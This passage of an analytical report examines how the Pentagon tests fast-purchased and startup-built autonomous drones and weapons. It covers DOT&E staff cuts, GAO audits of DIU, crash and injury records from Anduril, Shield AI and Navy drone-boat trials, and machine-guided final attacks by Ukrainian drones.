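DOT&E learns much more about each weapon but covers fewer of them. It approves test plans, evaluates the results and reports to the defense secretary and Congress. Its oversight list had 173 programs at the end of September 2025. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives the criteria for the list as a cost high enough for a major program, strong interest from Congress or the Pentagon, and a critical role in combat. DOT&E could therefore add a cheap drone, but its formal mandate centers on major programs. The annual report has separate entries for three uncrewed aircraft programs (the Army's air-launched drones, the Navy's MQ-25 tanker and its MQ-4C surveillance aircraft) but none for Replicator or Drone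 Dominance.

Secrecy hides more. DOT&E can oversee a classified program, but only officials and lawmakers with clearance see the findings.

### DIU counts its deals

GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) covers the 450 prototype agreements, worth about $1.7 billion, that DIU made in fiscal years 2016 through 2023. The auditors examined six of the larger projects closely. Two involved AI or targeting: an $8.3 million effort to detect interference with satellite navigation, and a $51.3 million effort on software that helps troops use public data to find targets. None of the six was a weapon that selects its own targets.

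DIU said that 62 of the agreements had led to production, and put its success rate at 51 percent of the projects in which at least one company had finished a prototype. Those 62 are about 14 percent of all 450 agreements, but that percentage is too harsh a measure because DIU often pays several companies to work on one problem and some prototypes were unfinished. Neither percentage is a good measure of quality, because a good prototype can fail to find a buyer. Two companies completed prototypes of a small undersea vehicle in 2019, and by the end of fiscal 2023 only one had a Navy production contract.

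DIU also missed its goal of signing agreements within 60 to 90 days. GAO found that 85 percent of awards took longer than 90 days, with an average of about 172 days. DIU kept the target but described it as an ideal. The delay came before the prototype phase, so testing did not cause it.

Three of DIU's five performance goals in those years had no consistent target or deadline, and none of the five measured how well the products performed in tests. In August 2023 DIU adopted a new aim of delivering technology in large quantities for the military's most critical needs. It planned to have measures for this aim by February 2024 but still had none in September 2024, although its funding had risen from $185 million to $983 million in a year. DIU accepted all of GAO's recommendations. William Russell, the GAO director responsible for the audit, told DefenseScoop (2025) that DIU had shown it could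 prototype and deliver technology quickly, and that goals and metrics would help its leaders judge the new effort.

### Where the prototype money went

The Pentagon committed $62.9 billion through other transaction agreements in fiscal years 2021 through 2024, 90 percent of it for prototypes. GAO found that the department does not know how many of those prototypes led to production. The department tracks production orders placed through these agreements but not those placed through standard contracts. For those, it relies on a yearly request to its contracting staff. For fiscal 2023, the staff listed 48 standard production contracts, but only seven were correctly listed, and most of the rest were other transaction agreements. Officials said they had accidentally left a field out of the request, and they restored it the following year.

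About half of the prototype money went through consortia, which are groups of companies and universities managed by an intermediary. In 395 of 2,431 consortium records from fiscal 2023 and 2024, about one in six, the federal database listed the intermediary instead of the member doing the work. If officials discovered a dangerous fault in one startup's recognition software, they could not rely on that database to find every project that involved the startup.

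GAO also studied 18 weapon and space programs that had used prototype agreements. They came from Army air defense, Army long-range weapons and military space systems, and most of the main contractors were traditional ones, so the sample provides little evidence about small drones. Ten had moved or planned to move to standard contracts for more development and testing before production. Only two planned to use the shortcut that lets a successful prototype go into production without another competition. Two others would deliver satellites through prototype agreements alone, and four had not decided.

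This is some evidence that other transactions don't generally let a weapon skip later tests. But officials told GAO that production through other transactions suits modified commercial products better than complex new weapons, and a startup's finished drone is more like a modified commercial product.

In one such purchase, the Army used an other transaction to develop a longer-range howitzer. It canceled the project in 2023 after finding that the upgraded gun could not withstand repeated firing. GAO attributed the failure mainly to immature technology, not the type of contract. In another, the Army signed a production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for Microsoft's augmented-reality headset. The program then had hardware and software problems. By April 2025, the Army had committed about $1.4 billion and was planning a new competition.

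### The five-year pathway

A contract type is separate from an acquisition pathway, the set of reviews a program must go through. The middle tier of acquisition is a pathway for prototyping or fielding a system within five years. The Pentagon can use it with either an other transaction or a standard contract.

In February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that DOT&E's action officers, who follow individual programs, told auditors the services could use the middle-tier pathway to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. Live-fire tests measure how well a system survives attack or how much damage it does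 to a target. GAO did not count cases in which the services had avoided tests this way.

The Pentagon's testing policies may be part of the problem. In December 2025 GAO compared them with practices it considers effective, such as involving testers early and getting repeated feedback from users. The policies for software and urgent purchases reflected some of these practices, but those for major programs and the middle tier, which together account for most weapons spending, largely did not. GAO reported that the Pentagon agreed with seven of its 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026 the Pentagon had carried out none of them, according to a letter from members of the armed services committees, published by Senator Warren's office (2026).

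### Uncrewed and AI-enabled systems

DOT&E's latest annual report, dated March 2026, lists uncrewed systems among the things the Pentagon lacks the means to test properly. The office wants ranges where several uncrewed systems can operate together safely, with radio frequencies set aside for them and instruments that record their effect on a mission. It also wants simulators that run an autonomous system's real software and hardware under realistic conditions.

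Test ranges also need more jammers, and more kinds of them, to reproduce the crowded radio environment of a modern war. Without them, testers might not learn anything useful about version 3 of the munition, which searches for targets without a radio link. They cannot use a range with one weak jammer to learn how 50 munitions would navigate while an enemy falsifies satellite signals across a whole valley.

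There is a shortage of testing staff as well as equipment. DOT&E says that measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems takes expertise in software integration and data analysis, and it plans to study how recent staff cuts have affected the testing workforce.

One possible remedy is to put testers inside DIU, where startups' products enter the acquisition system. Congress asked for work on a pilot program to create a test and evaluation cell there. DIU drafted a report on the idea, and DOT&E commented on it in April 2025, but the annual report still listed the work as in progress. Such a cell could help write success metrics before a company signs its agreement, when adding a count of wrong targets is easy. It would be less independent than DOT&E if it reported to the people whose projects it tested.

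### The cut to DOT&E

Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to evaluate weapons independently of those who buy and build them, and added live-fire testing to its duties in 1986. On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to reduce its staff and eliminate work that the law did not require or that others already did. In his memorandum, he forecast savings of more than $300 million a year and said the change would improve the forces' "lethality, readiness, and efficiency."

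The order cut the authorized civilian positions from 126 to 30. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the number had recovered to 45 by January 2026, but unevenly. The cyber assessment program fell from ten positions to five, then rose to nine. The land warfare group, which would presumably oversee a munition like the invented one, fell from 19 to four and had regained only one position. Hegseth also eliminated a directorate whose work included emerging technologies, and the deputy directors lost a rank that had put them roughly level with two-star generals when they dealt with the services, Military Times reported.

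The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later. Some removals were harmless. *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026) reports that programs had finished testing, merged or ended, and that DOT&E dropped the GBU-57 bunker-busting bomb after it worked in the June 2025 strikes on Iran. Others are harder to explain, such as the removal of operational testing of the Army's new rifle, reported in *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO).

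Even with the shorter list, DOT&E's workload grew from about two programs for each authorized civilian position before the cut to nearly four in January 2026. Action officers told GAO that they had taken on more programs, some in fields they did not know well. The end of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the previous staff would have caught.

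### The argument over duplication and delay

The services have their own test organizations, so the case for a smaller DOT&E is that a second office reviewing their plans can repeat work and delay weapons that troops need. Hegseth made the broader argument in a November 2025 speech, saying the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

DOT&E's leadership accepts part of this. Carroll Quade, then performing the director's duties, wrote in the annual report that testers should reduce or even eliminate the separation between company, developmental and operational testing. Combining the stages would let testers find faults while they are cheap to fix. It would also save money on test flights. If the munition's developers and an Army test unit shared 300 flights, neither would have to pay for 300 of its own.

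Critics answer that the people checking a test need to be independent of those who want the weapon. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, William LaPlante, a former Pentagon acquisition chief, argued that program managers and manufacturers may not tell leaders whether they tested properly. In their August letter, the lawmakers also asked how the Pentagon had accounted for the services reducing their own testing capabilities. If the services are making those reductions, the duplication argument is much weaker.

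There is little evidence that DOT&E delays programs. In fiscal 2025 it approved 87 test plans and rejected one because there were not enough resources to check the simulations the plan relied on. These figures suggest that DOT&E does not routinely block programs, but they do not show how long approvals took or what the attached conditions cost. As of May 2026, the Pentagon had not given Congress an analysis justifying the reorganization, according to Senator Warren's office. DOT&E had also missed a deadline to tell the defense committees how the change affected its work.

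By the end of July 2026, the Pentagon had removed all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from the office's website, citing operational security. POGO points out that one law requires an unclassified version and another requires the Pentagon to post such reports online.

### What Congress did about the money

For 2026, Congress resisted the cut. According to a news report carried by ArcaMax, its spending agreement provided $336 million for Pentagon test activities, including DOT&E, about $18 million more than the White House had requested. The negotiators also expressed concern about the staff reductions, but in nonbinding language. The defense policy act for that year requires the defense secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties.

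The two-thirds budget cut that Liang reported is the Pentagon's proposal for 2027. The Senate's defense policy bill for that year would give the office more work.

Congress had not settled the matter by mid-November 2026. The Senate's 2027 defense spending bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was still a draft awaiting the committee's vote. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $92 billion more than the administration's discretionary request and lists drones, munitions and shipbuilding among the priorities for that money. The list, which the committee says is incomplete, does not include testing.

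### Did speed reduce testing?

The best official evidence on the quality of testing comes from the annual report of DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office. In fiscal 2025 the office judged the testing of 26 systems and found it adequate for 16, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four. Among the reasons it gives for the weaker results are that some systems went to troops early without operational testing and that the tested version sometimes differed from the fielded one. The second problem is a particular danger for a startup that changes its software every two weeks. In ten of its 28 system evaluations, DOT&E could not fully assess performance because early fielding and early tests had produced too little data.

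Speed reduced testing for some weapons, or at least postponed it. DOT&E does not say how many of the ten weak test efforts were due to speed, and the overall share with adequate testing was about the same as in the previous nine years. If testing had declined generally, that share would probably have fallen, unless the least-tested weapons were never on the oversight list.

The audits of DIU and of other transaction agreements support only the narrower conclusion that the Pentagon keeps poor records of what its fast purchases achieve. They do not compare the number or difficulty of tests in fast and slow programs. The contract database would not show whether a startup had flown its munition 1,000 times against realistic decoys or ten times over an empty field.

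To settle the question, auditors would need a record of each weapon's trials before fielding, including the number of trials, the conditions, the software version and the number of attacks on wrong targets. The Pentagon could use every prototype agreement to require that companies supply this record.

### Slow programs also produce faulty weapons

Traditional weapons buying is a poor safety standard for judging startups. The M16 rifle malfunctioned in the hands of soldiers in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York air defense gun failed in tests. Congress created DOT&E in response to both, according to POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*. Congress added the live-fire requirement after unrealistic tests of how well the Bradley fighting vehicle would survive attack.

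The problems did not end there. DOT&E's evaluations, which mostly cover large programs, are often unfavorable:

| DOT&E's finding | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective: units can carry out their missions with it | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable: reliable, available and safe enough to use | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable against expected threats | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

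The systems that did not meet the standard include partial successes as well as failures. The 2025 figures also cover very few systems. If the true rate of effectiveness had stayed at 53 percent, four or fewer of 11 systems would still succeed about one year in five. The fall in suitability is less likely to be luck, since a fall at least that large would happen only about 6 percent of the time if the true rate had not changed. But the longer record shows that years of development do not reliably produce a weapon that works.

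The average time to deliver a capability has risen to more than 12 years, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026). Air Force Times reported that 46 of 72 programs in the same GAO assessment had cost increases, totaling $122 billion.

An independent office tested the weapons in these programs and recorded their faults, an advantage most startup purchases lack. An Army commander can learn from DOT&E that a vehicle breaks down too often and bring more mechanics. For a $5,000 munition outside the oversight list, the commander may have only the company's figures and the buying unit's impressions. No official failure rate exists for startup-built autonomous weapons as a group, so the 53 percent cannot show whether they are better or worse.

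## What happened in trials of startup-built systems

No official failure rate is available, so outsiders learn about startups' trials mainly from journalists, who hear of crashes from insiders, and from the companies, which announce successes. Most of the known failures were ordinary breakdowns unrelated to choosing targets. A few are relevant to whether people could control the machine, and fewer still to what it might have hit. No public account of these trials mentions a test of whether an attack would have been lawful.

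### Drone boats off California

In July 2025 the Navy was testing drone boats off California when one stalled. While officials tried to fix the software fault, a second boat struck the stalled boat's starboard side, shot over its deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters reporter David Jeans found that Saronic had built one of the boats and its rival BlackSea Technologies the other. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage in which the moving boat approaches at high speed, hits a wave and rides up.

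A few weeks earlier, another BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat that was towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

A person with direct knowledge told Jeans that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including failed communication between the boats' onboard systems and the outside software that directed them. When one company builds the boat and another writes the autonomy software, each can test its own product thoroughly without anyone testing the two together. Yet a stop command may have to pass through both, from the operator through the autonomy software to the boat's engine controls.

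After the collision, DIU indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, a large, established contractor that supplied software for some of the boats. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the accidents.

More than a dozen boats running Anduril's Lattice software stopped during a Navy test in May, The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) reported. The boats idled automatically because they had not followed their instructions, according to the summary in The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Stopping is often the right response to such a fault, and Directive 3000.09 has a similar requirement for a weapon that cannot stay within its limits. But the idle boats became a hazard to other vessels in the exercise, Sherwood News noted, and in July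 a moving boat hit a stalled one. Boats that operate in groups therefore need a way to stop that also keeps other boats from hitting them.

None of these reports mentions a weapon aboard. The accidents still matter for armed boats, because an operator who cannot reliably stop a boat's engine has little reason to trust the command to stop its gun. Another Saronic vessel, the Marauder, has since completed its evaluation at sea and entered production for the Navy.

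### Anduril's crashes and its first jet flight

In November 2025 a military plane released an Altius drone over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida to test whether it could fly and conduct surveillance. The drone fell 8,000 feet nose first into the ground. A second Altius spiraled down in a separate test shortly afterward. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* took both accounts from an Air Force test summary and did not report a cause.

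Reuters also verified a video of a Ghost X, a small reconnaissance drone that resembles a helicopter, spinning out of control and crashing near soldiers. The crash happened at an Army exercise in Hohenfels, Germany, that began in January 2025. Anduril said that a rotor problem had caused the crash and that it had fixed the problem. An Army spokesman said the drone had performed strongly in cold, in heat and at high altitude, although units wanted better power management in extreme cold.

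Anduril had two more setbacks in the summer of 2025. One of its systems for intercepting drones crashed during a test and started a 22-acre fire. In August a mechanical problem damaged the engine of its uncrewed fighter jet, the YFQ-44A or Fury, before a planned test flight. A nail caused the damage, according to The Daily Wire's *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure*.

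An Anduril spokeswoman told Reuters that the crashes it had documented were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, and that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. The company told the Journal that its method was to test constantly and fail often: "We do fail… a lot." Brian Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, told Semafor that he blamed the bad news on people who "get grumpy" when a newcomer disrupts their industry.

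The Fury flew about two months after the engine damage. Cushman (2025), in *Anduril's YFQ-44A CCA makes first flight*, reported that the flight came 556 days after development began. The flight was semi-autonomous, which here describes how the jet flew, not how it would select targets.

Established companies also have accidents in early flight testing. General Atomics, which has built military drones for decades, paused flights of its rival aircraft, the YFQ-42A, after a mishap following takeoff on April 6, 2026. It announced this the same day and said that no one was hurt (General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026)).

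### Injuries and crashes involving the V-BAT

Shield AI's V-BAT is an uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft that takes off and lands vertically and costs about $1 million. In April 2024 its propeller partially severed three fingers of a US Navy sailor who was helping it land. Shield AI then added new landing gear and warning stickers, and changed the aircraft so that nobody had to help it launch or land, according to DroneXL (2026).

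On May 12, 2026, the propeller of a Shield AI V-BAT drone severed two fingers of a Romanian Navy official and fractured a third during a company training exercise on a boat off Texas. Jeans first reported the injury in *Drone crashes and severed fingers at a $13 billion Silicon Valley military*. Shield AI blamed an unspecified violation of safety procedures and said the product was not defective. Romania's defense ministry said it was investigating and that it was too early to assign fault.

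eWeek's *Shield AI’s $12.7B Rise Faces Questions Over Drone Crashes, Severed Fingers* quotes Shield AI co-founder Brandon Tseng as saying in 2025 that the V-BAT had "a perfect record of no injuries when following trained procedures." That claim is hard to disprove, because the company can attribute almost any injury to someone's departure from procedure. Directive 3000.09, by contrast, counts human error as a cause of weapon failure, and the designers still have a problem to solve if trained people keep putting their hands near a propeller.

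The V-BAT also crashes often. Two people with knowledge of the matter told Jeans that crashes during tests and training had destroyed more than 50 of the about 200 upgraded V-BATs in Shield AI's internal fleet over 18 months. The company did not comment on those crashes, but said its customers had experienced only ten "operational mishaps" since early 2025 and that the aircraft had flown 18,000 hours since 2019. Both accounts could be true, since they describe different fleets. If the 18,000 hours include the company's own flights, V-BATs have crashed at least once every 360 flight hours on average.

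In February 2026 Shield AI announced that it was pausing flights for several weeks to find the causes of a particularly bad run of crashes. One crash had started a grass fire in Texas that burned more than 40 acres.

The incident most relevant to autonomous weapons occurred in July 2025, when two employees flew a small Cessna near a V-BAT drone to test new software for detecting and avoiding other aircraft. The drone did not detect the Cessna, which was also carrying one employee's young son, and the employees had to steer away. No one was harmed. If a munition's software failed to detect a bus beside its target, that would be the same kind of error, but there might be nobody in a position to correct it.

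Also in July 2025, the V-BAT passed an operational test with the US Coast Guard. Shield AI (2025) announced that the aircraft scored 100 percent on all key measures during four days of flights from the cutter *Midgett*. This result is consistent with the near miss because a pass covers only what the test measured. The test was also short. If the aircraft flew three times a day, twelve flights without a failure would show only that its success rate was at least 78 percent.

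A year later the V-BAT received a European safety authorization for flights at sea and completed a pilot project with the EU border agency, according to Shield AI's *V-BAT achieves SORA SAIL III operational authorization, completes Frontex maritime pilot project* (2026). The authorization is useful evidence about flight safety because it was issued by Italy's aviation authority rather than by a customer who wanted the drone.

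### Trials that involved finding a target

Few public accounts describe a drone finding its own way to a target under enemy interference. *Jammed and confused* (Albon, 2025) is the most detailed, an eyewitness report on a DIU trial in Alaska in June 2025. The trial was part of Artemis, a project to find cheap long-range attack drones that could navigate and strike while an enemy jammed their signals. The two companies that flew drones there were AV, the established manufacturer of the Switchblade, and a smaller firm called Dragoon.

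On the second day, AV's drone repeatedly failed to find its target under jamming, then crashed into a hill. Dragoon's drone flew past its target, hit the ground and burned. By the end of the trial, both companies' drones had made impacts and were coming closer to their targets. Trent Emeneker, who ran the project for DIU, said the results were not what he had hoped, but it was too early to say how much jamming or software bugs were to blame.

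These failures are directly relevant to unintended engagements. The hill was on an empty range, but a one-way attack drone that loses its target in war still carries a warhead to wherever it comes down. Testers therefore need to record where misses land as well as how many there are. Fifty misses within 20 meters of a tank in a field endanger civilians less than five that fly on toward a village.

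Software handled more of the tasks in two trials in 2026. In a live-fire test in January, several small attack drones running software from the startup Auterion struck separate targets in quick succession after a lead drone gave them initial guidance, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*. Auterion's chief executive said the US military might deploy the swarm software by the end of the year. The classification of such a swarm under Directive 3000.09 depends on whether a person had picked each target, which is unclear from the account.

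L3Harris (2026) announced that in July, Shield AI's Hivemind software commanded an L3Harris aircraft that detected, analyzed and responded to electromagnetic threats "without human intervention." This was electronic warfare, so a mistake would probably do less harm than a misdirected warhead. The test was the combined system's first flight, following a simulated test in February. A single success can show that the parts work together, but not how often they would respond to the wrong signal.

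### The Drone Dominance fly-offs

The Pentagon's two Drone Dominance competitions are the largest public trials of startups' attack drones.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Place and time | Fort Benning, Georgia, February–March 2026 | Fort Carson, Colorado, late summer 2026 |
| Entrants | 25 companies | 19 companies with 23 drone models |
| Flights | About 800 | 1,858 |
| Range result | 24% of drones reached 10 km | All 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 km |
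| Planned orders | About 30,000 drones | About 60,000 drones |

In the first round, soldiers flew the drones after only two hours of training. Skycutter, a British company working with Ukraine's Skyfall, came first with 99.3 points out of 100. Neros, of California, came second with 87.5, and six of the 11 winners scored between 70 and 73. The scores combine performance on the long-range and urban missions with soldiers' opinions and each company's estimated production capacity, so they are not hit rates.

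Officials called the leaderboard "a snapshot" of how the invited companies did on these missions, not a list of the best drones in America (DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (2026)). Autonomy Global reported that Metz, the program's leader, said weather and differences between operators had added noise to the data. The soldiers' answers when asked whether they would take the drone to battle correlated with all the other data.

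Inside Unmanned Systems identifies the winning drone as the Shrike 10 Fiber, which trails up to 12.4 miles of optical cable. An enemy cannot jam the cable, so the operator keeps a clear picture and can steer until impact. This avoids the usual choice between losing contact and handing the attack to software, but the cable adds weight and cost and limits the drone's range.

The second round seems to have gone much better, but the range results from the two rounds may not be comparable. In the program's announcement, quoted by Harper (2026) in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, officials set them side by side as evidence of improvement. The first figure is a share of drones, while the second may mean only that each model reached 15 kilometers at least once. A model that reached that distance in 24 percent of its flights would have a 94 percent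 chance of doing so at least once in ten flights.

The second round's entrants had also passed a harder selection. A qualifying event in Michigan in June tested 79 systems from 49 companies, according to Alaska Native News' *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026). Officials had picked the first round's entrants, by contrast, from written applications. The drones probably improved, since the distance was longer and several companies had months of feedback, but these figures do not measure how much.

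The increase in flights is a clearer improvement. If the organizers divided the flights evenly, each model flew about 81 times, compared with about 32 flights per company in the first round. A model that flew 81 times without a failure would have demonstrated a success rate of at least 96 percent. The announced results include rankings and distances, but not how many flights failed or whether any drone hit the wrong object.

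Perennial Autonomy won the long-range category of the Pentagon's drone competition, and Neros won the close-quarters category. Neros said its drone can fly itself to a target that an operator has selected, which would make it a semi-autonomous weapon. Perennial praised its drones' "precise, autonomous engagement" in a press release, but that phrase doesn't specify whether an operator or the drone selects the target. The Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial, according to *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (Terrill, 2026).

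Deliveries from the first round were late, but apparently not because of testing. By August 25, companies had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones on the program's order tracker, all of which were due within four and a half months. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) attributes the delay mainly to a shortage of parts made outside China. Every drone that Skycutter and two other winners had delivered was still awaiting inspection, possibly because of faulty components or just paperwork.

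### Why the known cases give no failure rate

Reuters could not determine how many Altius test flights had failed. Anduril gave a rough number of tests and a total of flight hours but no number of failures, so the failure rate cannot be calculated from its figures.

Ranking companies' drones by the number of crashes reported in the news can put them in the wrong order. Suppose company A flies its drone 1,000 times and crashes 20 times, while company B flies 50 times and crashes 10 times. B's drone is ten times as likely to crash on any given flight. But if insiders tell reporters about one crash in five, readers will hear of four crashes at A and two at B, and may conclude that B's drone is better. A famous company also attracts more reporters, so a larger share of its crashes may become public.

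Companies have good reason not to publicize accidents. The 2024 injury reduced Shield AI's revenue that year, according to Fortune (2025). Companies do regularly publicize successes. In the three months after Reuters revealed the second injury, Shield AI announced tests and partnerships in Taiwan and on a satellite. It also announced that the X-BAT, a jet that had not yet flown, was the official autonomous aircraft of the Army-Navy football game.

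Even a complete list of crashes would need to separate test flights from customer flights, because engineers who fly a new aircraft to its limits should lose more of them than a customer on routine patrol. The 50 V-BATs lost from the company's fleet therefore cannot be used to predict how many a navy would lose, nor can the ten mishaps reported by customers be used to judge how the aircraft behaves at its limits. The incident repository in the Senate's defense bill could provide the missing incident counts, but the Pentagon would also need a full record of each weapon's trials to calculate rates.

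### When failing early is a good defense

Anduril's defenders argue that trials exist to produce failures. Madeline Hart, who co-wrote a book with the technology chief of Palantir, a defense software company, says an explosion on a test range is better than one on the battlefield, and that testing to failure helped America build better weapons than the Soviet Union. Schimpf compared Anduril's treatment to that of SpaceX, which established contractors also criticized while it was lowering the cost of spaceflight.

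The argument is sound but incomplete. A company that never crashes a prototype is probably testing too gently, and a rotor fault found at an exercise in Germany is one that soldiers will not discover in combat. Punishing every failure would also encourage companies to choose easy tests. But a crash is useful only if somebody records the failure accurately, tells the buyer, and fixes the fault before troops depend on the product.

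Test records are easiest to trust when the buyer writes them. The Air Force wrote its own summary of the Altius crashes, so the evidence did not depend on Anduril. Shield AI produces and reviews its own mishap reports. Jacob Miller, a former product manager there, alleges in a whistleblower complaint that the company falsified or removed data in those reports and used the results to help win contracts. He also alleges that Shield AI told the Greek military that a V-BAT was flying autonomously when a person was piloting it. The company says Miller's claims lack merit, and no court has ruled on them.

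If the allegation about Greece is true, it is more serious for human control than most of the crashes, because buyers can see when a drone crashes. A buyer who mistakes a pilot's skill for the software's has no reason to ask for more tests, and may later send the drone out without a pilot.

The comparison with SpaceX is weaker here because outsiders may not be able to see when a drone fails. Rocket explosions are usually public, and customers can count the launches. If a drone attacks the wrong truck on a closed range, the testers' records may be the only evidence. Testing cannot reveal this kind of error at all unless the range includes objects the drone should not attack.

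A buyer can check whether the fixes work. If a company's aircraft crash ten times in their first 1,000 flight hours and the company repairs each fault properly, they should crash less often in the next 1,000. The V-BAT's run of crashes in early 2026 came about a year after the upgrade, which doesn't fit that pattern, although Shield AI may have been flying more or testing harder. A monthly count of crashes and flight hours would help settle the question.

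The military can also order more of a system before its faults are fixed. On the day of the Air Force's Altius demonstration, the Pentagon announced an order worth up to $50 million for more of the drones. The order was part of a contract for testing, training and support, so some of the drones may be used to find further faults. But whoever approved it almost certainly did so without taking that day's result into account. The argument does not apply to the Romanian official's injury, because it happened while Shield AI was training a customer to use a product it had already sold.

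Faults in one product can carry over to the next. Shield AI's X-BAT jet is to use the same flight controls as the V-BAT, according to a company presentation to the Indian government that Jeans reviewed. When he asked the Pentagon whether this was a concern, a spokesperson answered that its mandate was to "embrace risk, break things, and deliver capabilities at speed and scale." The Navy's extra $150 million for the jet came four months later, according to *Shield AI expects to fly its unmanned fighter jet within months* (Williams, 2026). The V-BAT's full crash reports would be worth reading before the jet carries weapons.

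## What use in Ukraine and other wars shows

Drones that companies send to Ukraine face jamming and tactics that few test ranges can reproduce, so the war has become the main source of evidence on how startups' weapons perform under attack.

### How foreign companies test in Ukraine

In July 2025 Brave1, a Ukrainian state body that supports defense technology, invited foreign companies to test their latest weapons at the front, according to Arab News' *Ukraine offers its front line as test bed for foreign weapons* (2025). Digital State UA's *Ukraine Becomes Real-Time Lab for Global Military Innovation* reports that the German arms maker Diehl was the first to complete a trial, which used a ground robot. About 45 companies had applied by August, according to Defense Mirror's *Some 45 Foreign Firms Apply To Test Weapons in Ukraine*.

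By May 2026 the number had reached the hundreds, according to technewsforg33ks' *Western arms makers are lining up to test their weapons on Ukraine's battlefields* (2026). A company that gets a permit can test its product at a proving ground under near-combat conditions, or let Ukraine run the tests. Brave1 then puts the company in touch with soldiers, who suggest changes. Only some companies receive data from front-line use, so a product advertised as "tested in Ukraine" may never have been in combat.

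The main attraction of testing in Ukraine is speed. Brave1's head, Andriy Hrytseniuk, said that companies do not wait months for permits and get feedback almost instantly. The soldiers who fly Helsing's HX-2 attack drone in DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) have a support chat with the company. According to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews, Ukrainian companies also train small recognition models on small sets of pictures and can retrain them quickly when Russian troops change their camouflage.

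A company that uses small models and is in direct contact with users can change its software within days of a complaint. These changes improve the product but make its combat record harder to interpret, because the record mixes results from many versions.

### How a drone finishes an attack without its pilot

Many of the attack drones at the front are FPV (first-person view) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera. Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that block radio signals within about 200 to 300 meters. A pilot can therefore control a drone for kilometers and lose it seconds before it hits. In machine-guided final approach, often called last-mile targeting, software steers the drone through the jammed area.

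The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated its drone guidance system to CSIS. The system consists of a camera and a small computer that together cost about $50 to $100. The pilot finds a truck in a magnified part of the screen and flips a switch, and a red square appears around the truck. One algorithm follows the truck through the video while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps correcting the truck's outline. With VGI-9, another widely used system, the pilot can still make small corrections while the link to the drone works, for example to hit a tank where its armor is thinnest, and the drone continues alone if the link fails.

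A drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour crosses 300 meters in about 11 seconds, which leaves little time for the situation to change. Some systems work alone for much longer. ZIR, a Ukrainian guidance kit, can operate without a pilot from up to 3 kilometers away, a distance that takes nearly two minutes to cover at the same speed. In that time, a truck moving at 40 kilometers an hour could travel more than a kilometer and pass from an empty road into a village.

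These drones would count as semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09 because the pilot picks the target, as in version 1 of the invented loitering munition. The HX-2 is also semi-autonomous, but its pilot does less. The software finds a target, the pilot confirms it, and the drone flies on by itself. According to the pilot DW interviewed, the software cannot tell whether a target has already been destroyed, so the confirmation still catches errors.

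Software can also influence which target a drone attacks after the pilot has chosen one. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters that his system had learned to recognize cars and motorcycles, and that if he placed his mark from two or three kilometers away, the system would adjust to the car (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*). This helps when the mark is slightly off, but if two vehicles are close together, the software may determine which one the drone attacks.

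### How much machine guidance improves the hit rate

Published hit rates suggest a large improvement. The main figures come from CSIS, Reuters reporting carried in The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, and DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025).

| Source | Flown by hand | With machine guidance | Basis for the guided figure |
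|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 10–20%; skilled pilots 30–50% | 70–80% | Interviews with soldiers and companies |
| The Christian Science Monitor | 30–50%; new pilots as low as 10% | About 80% | A prediction made in 2024 |
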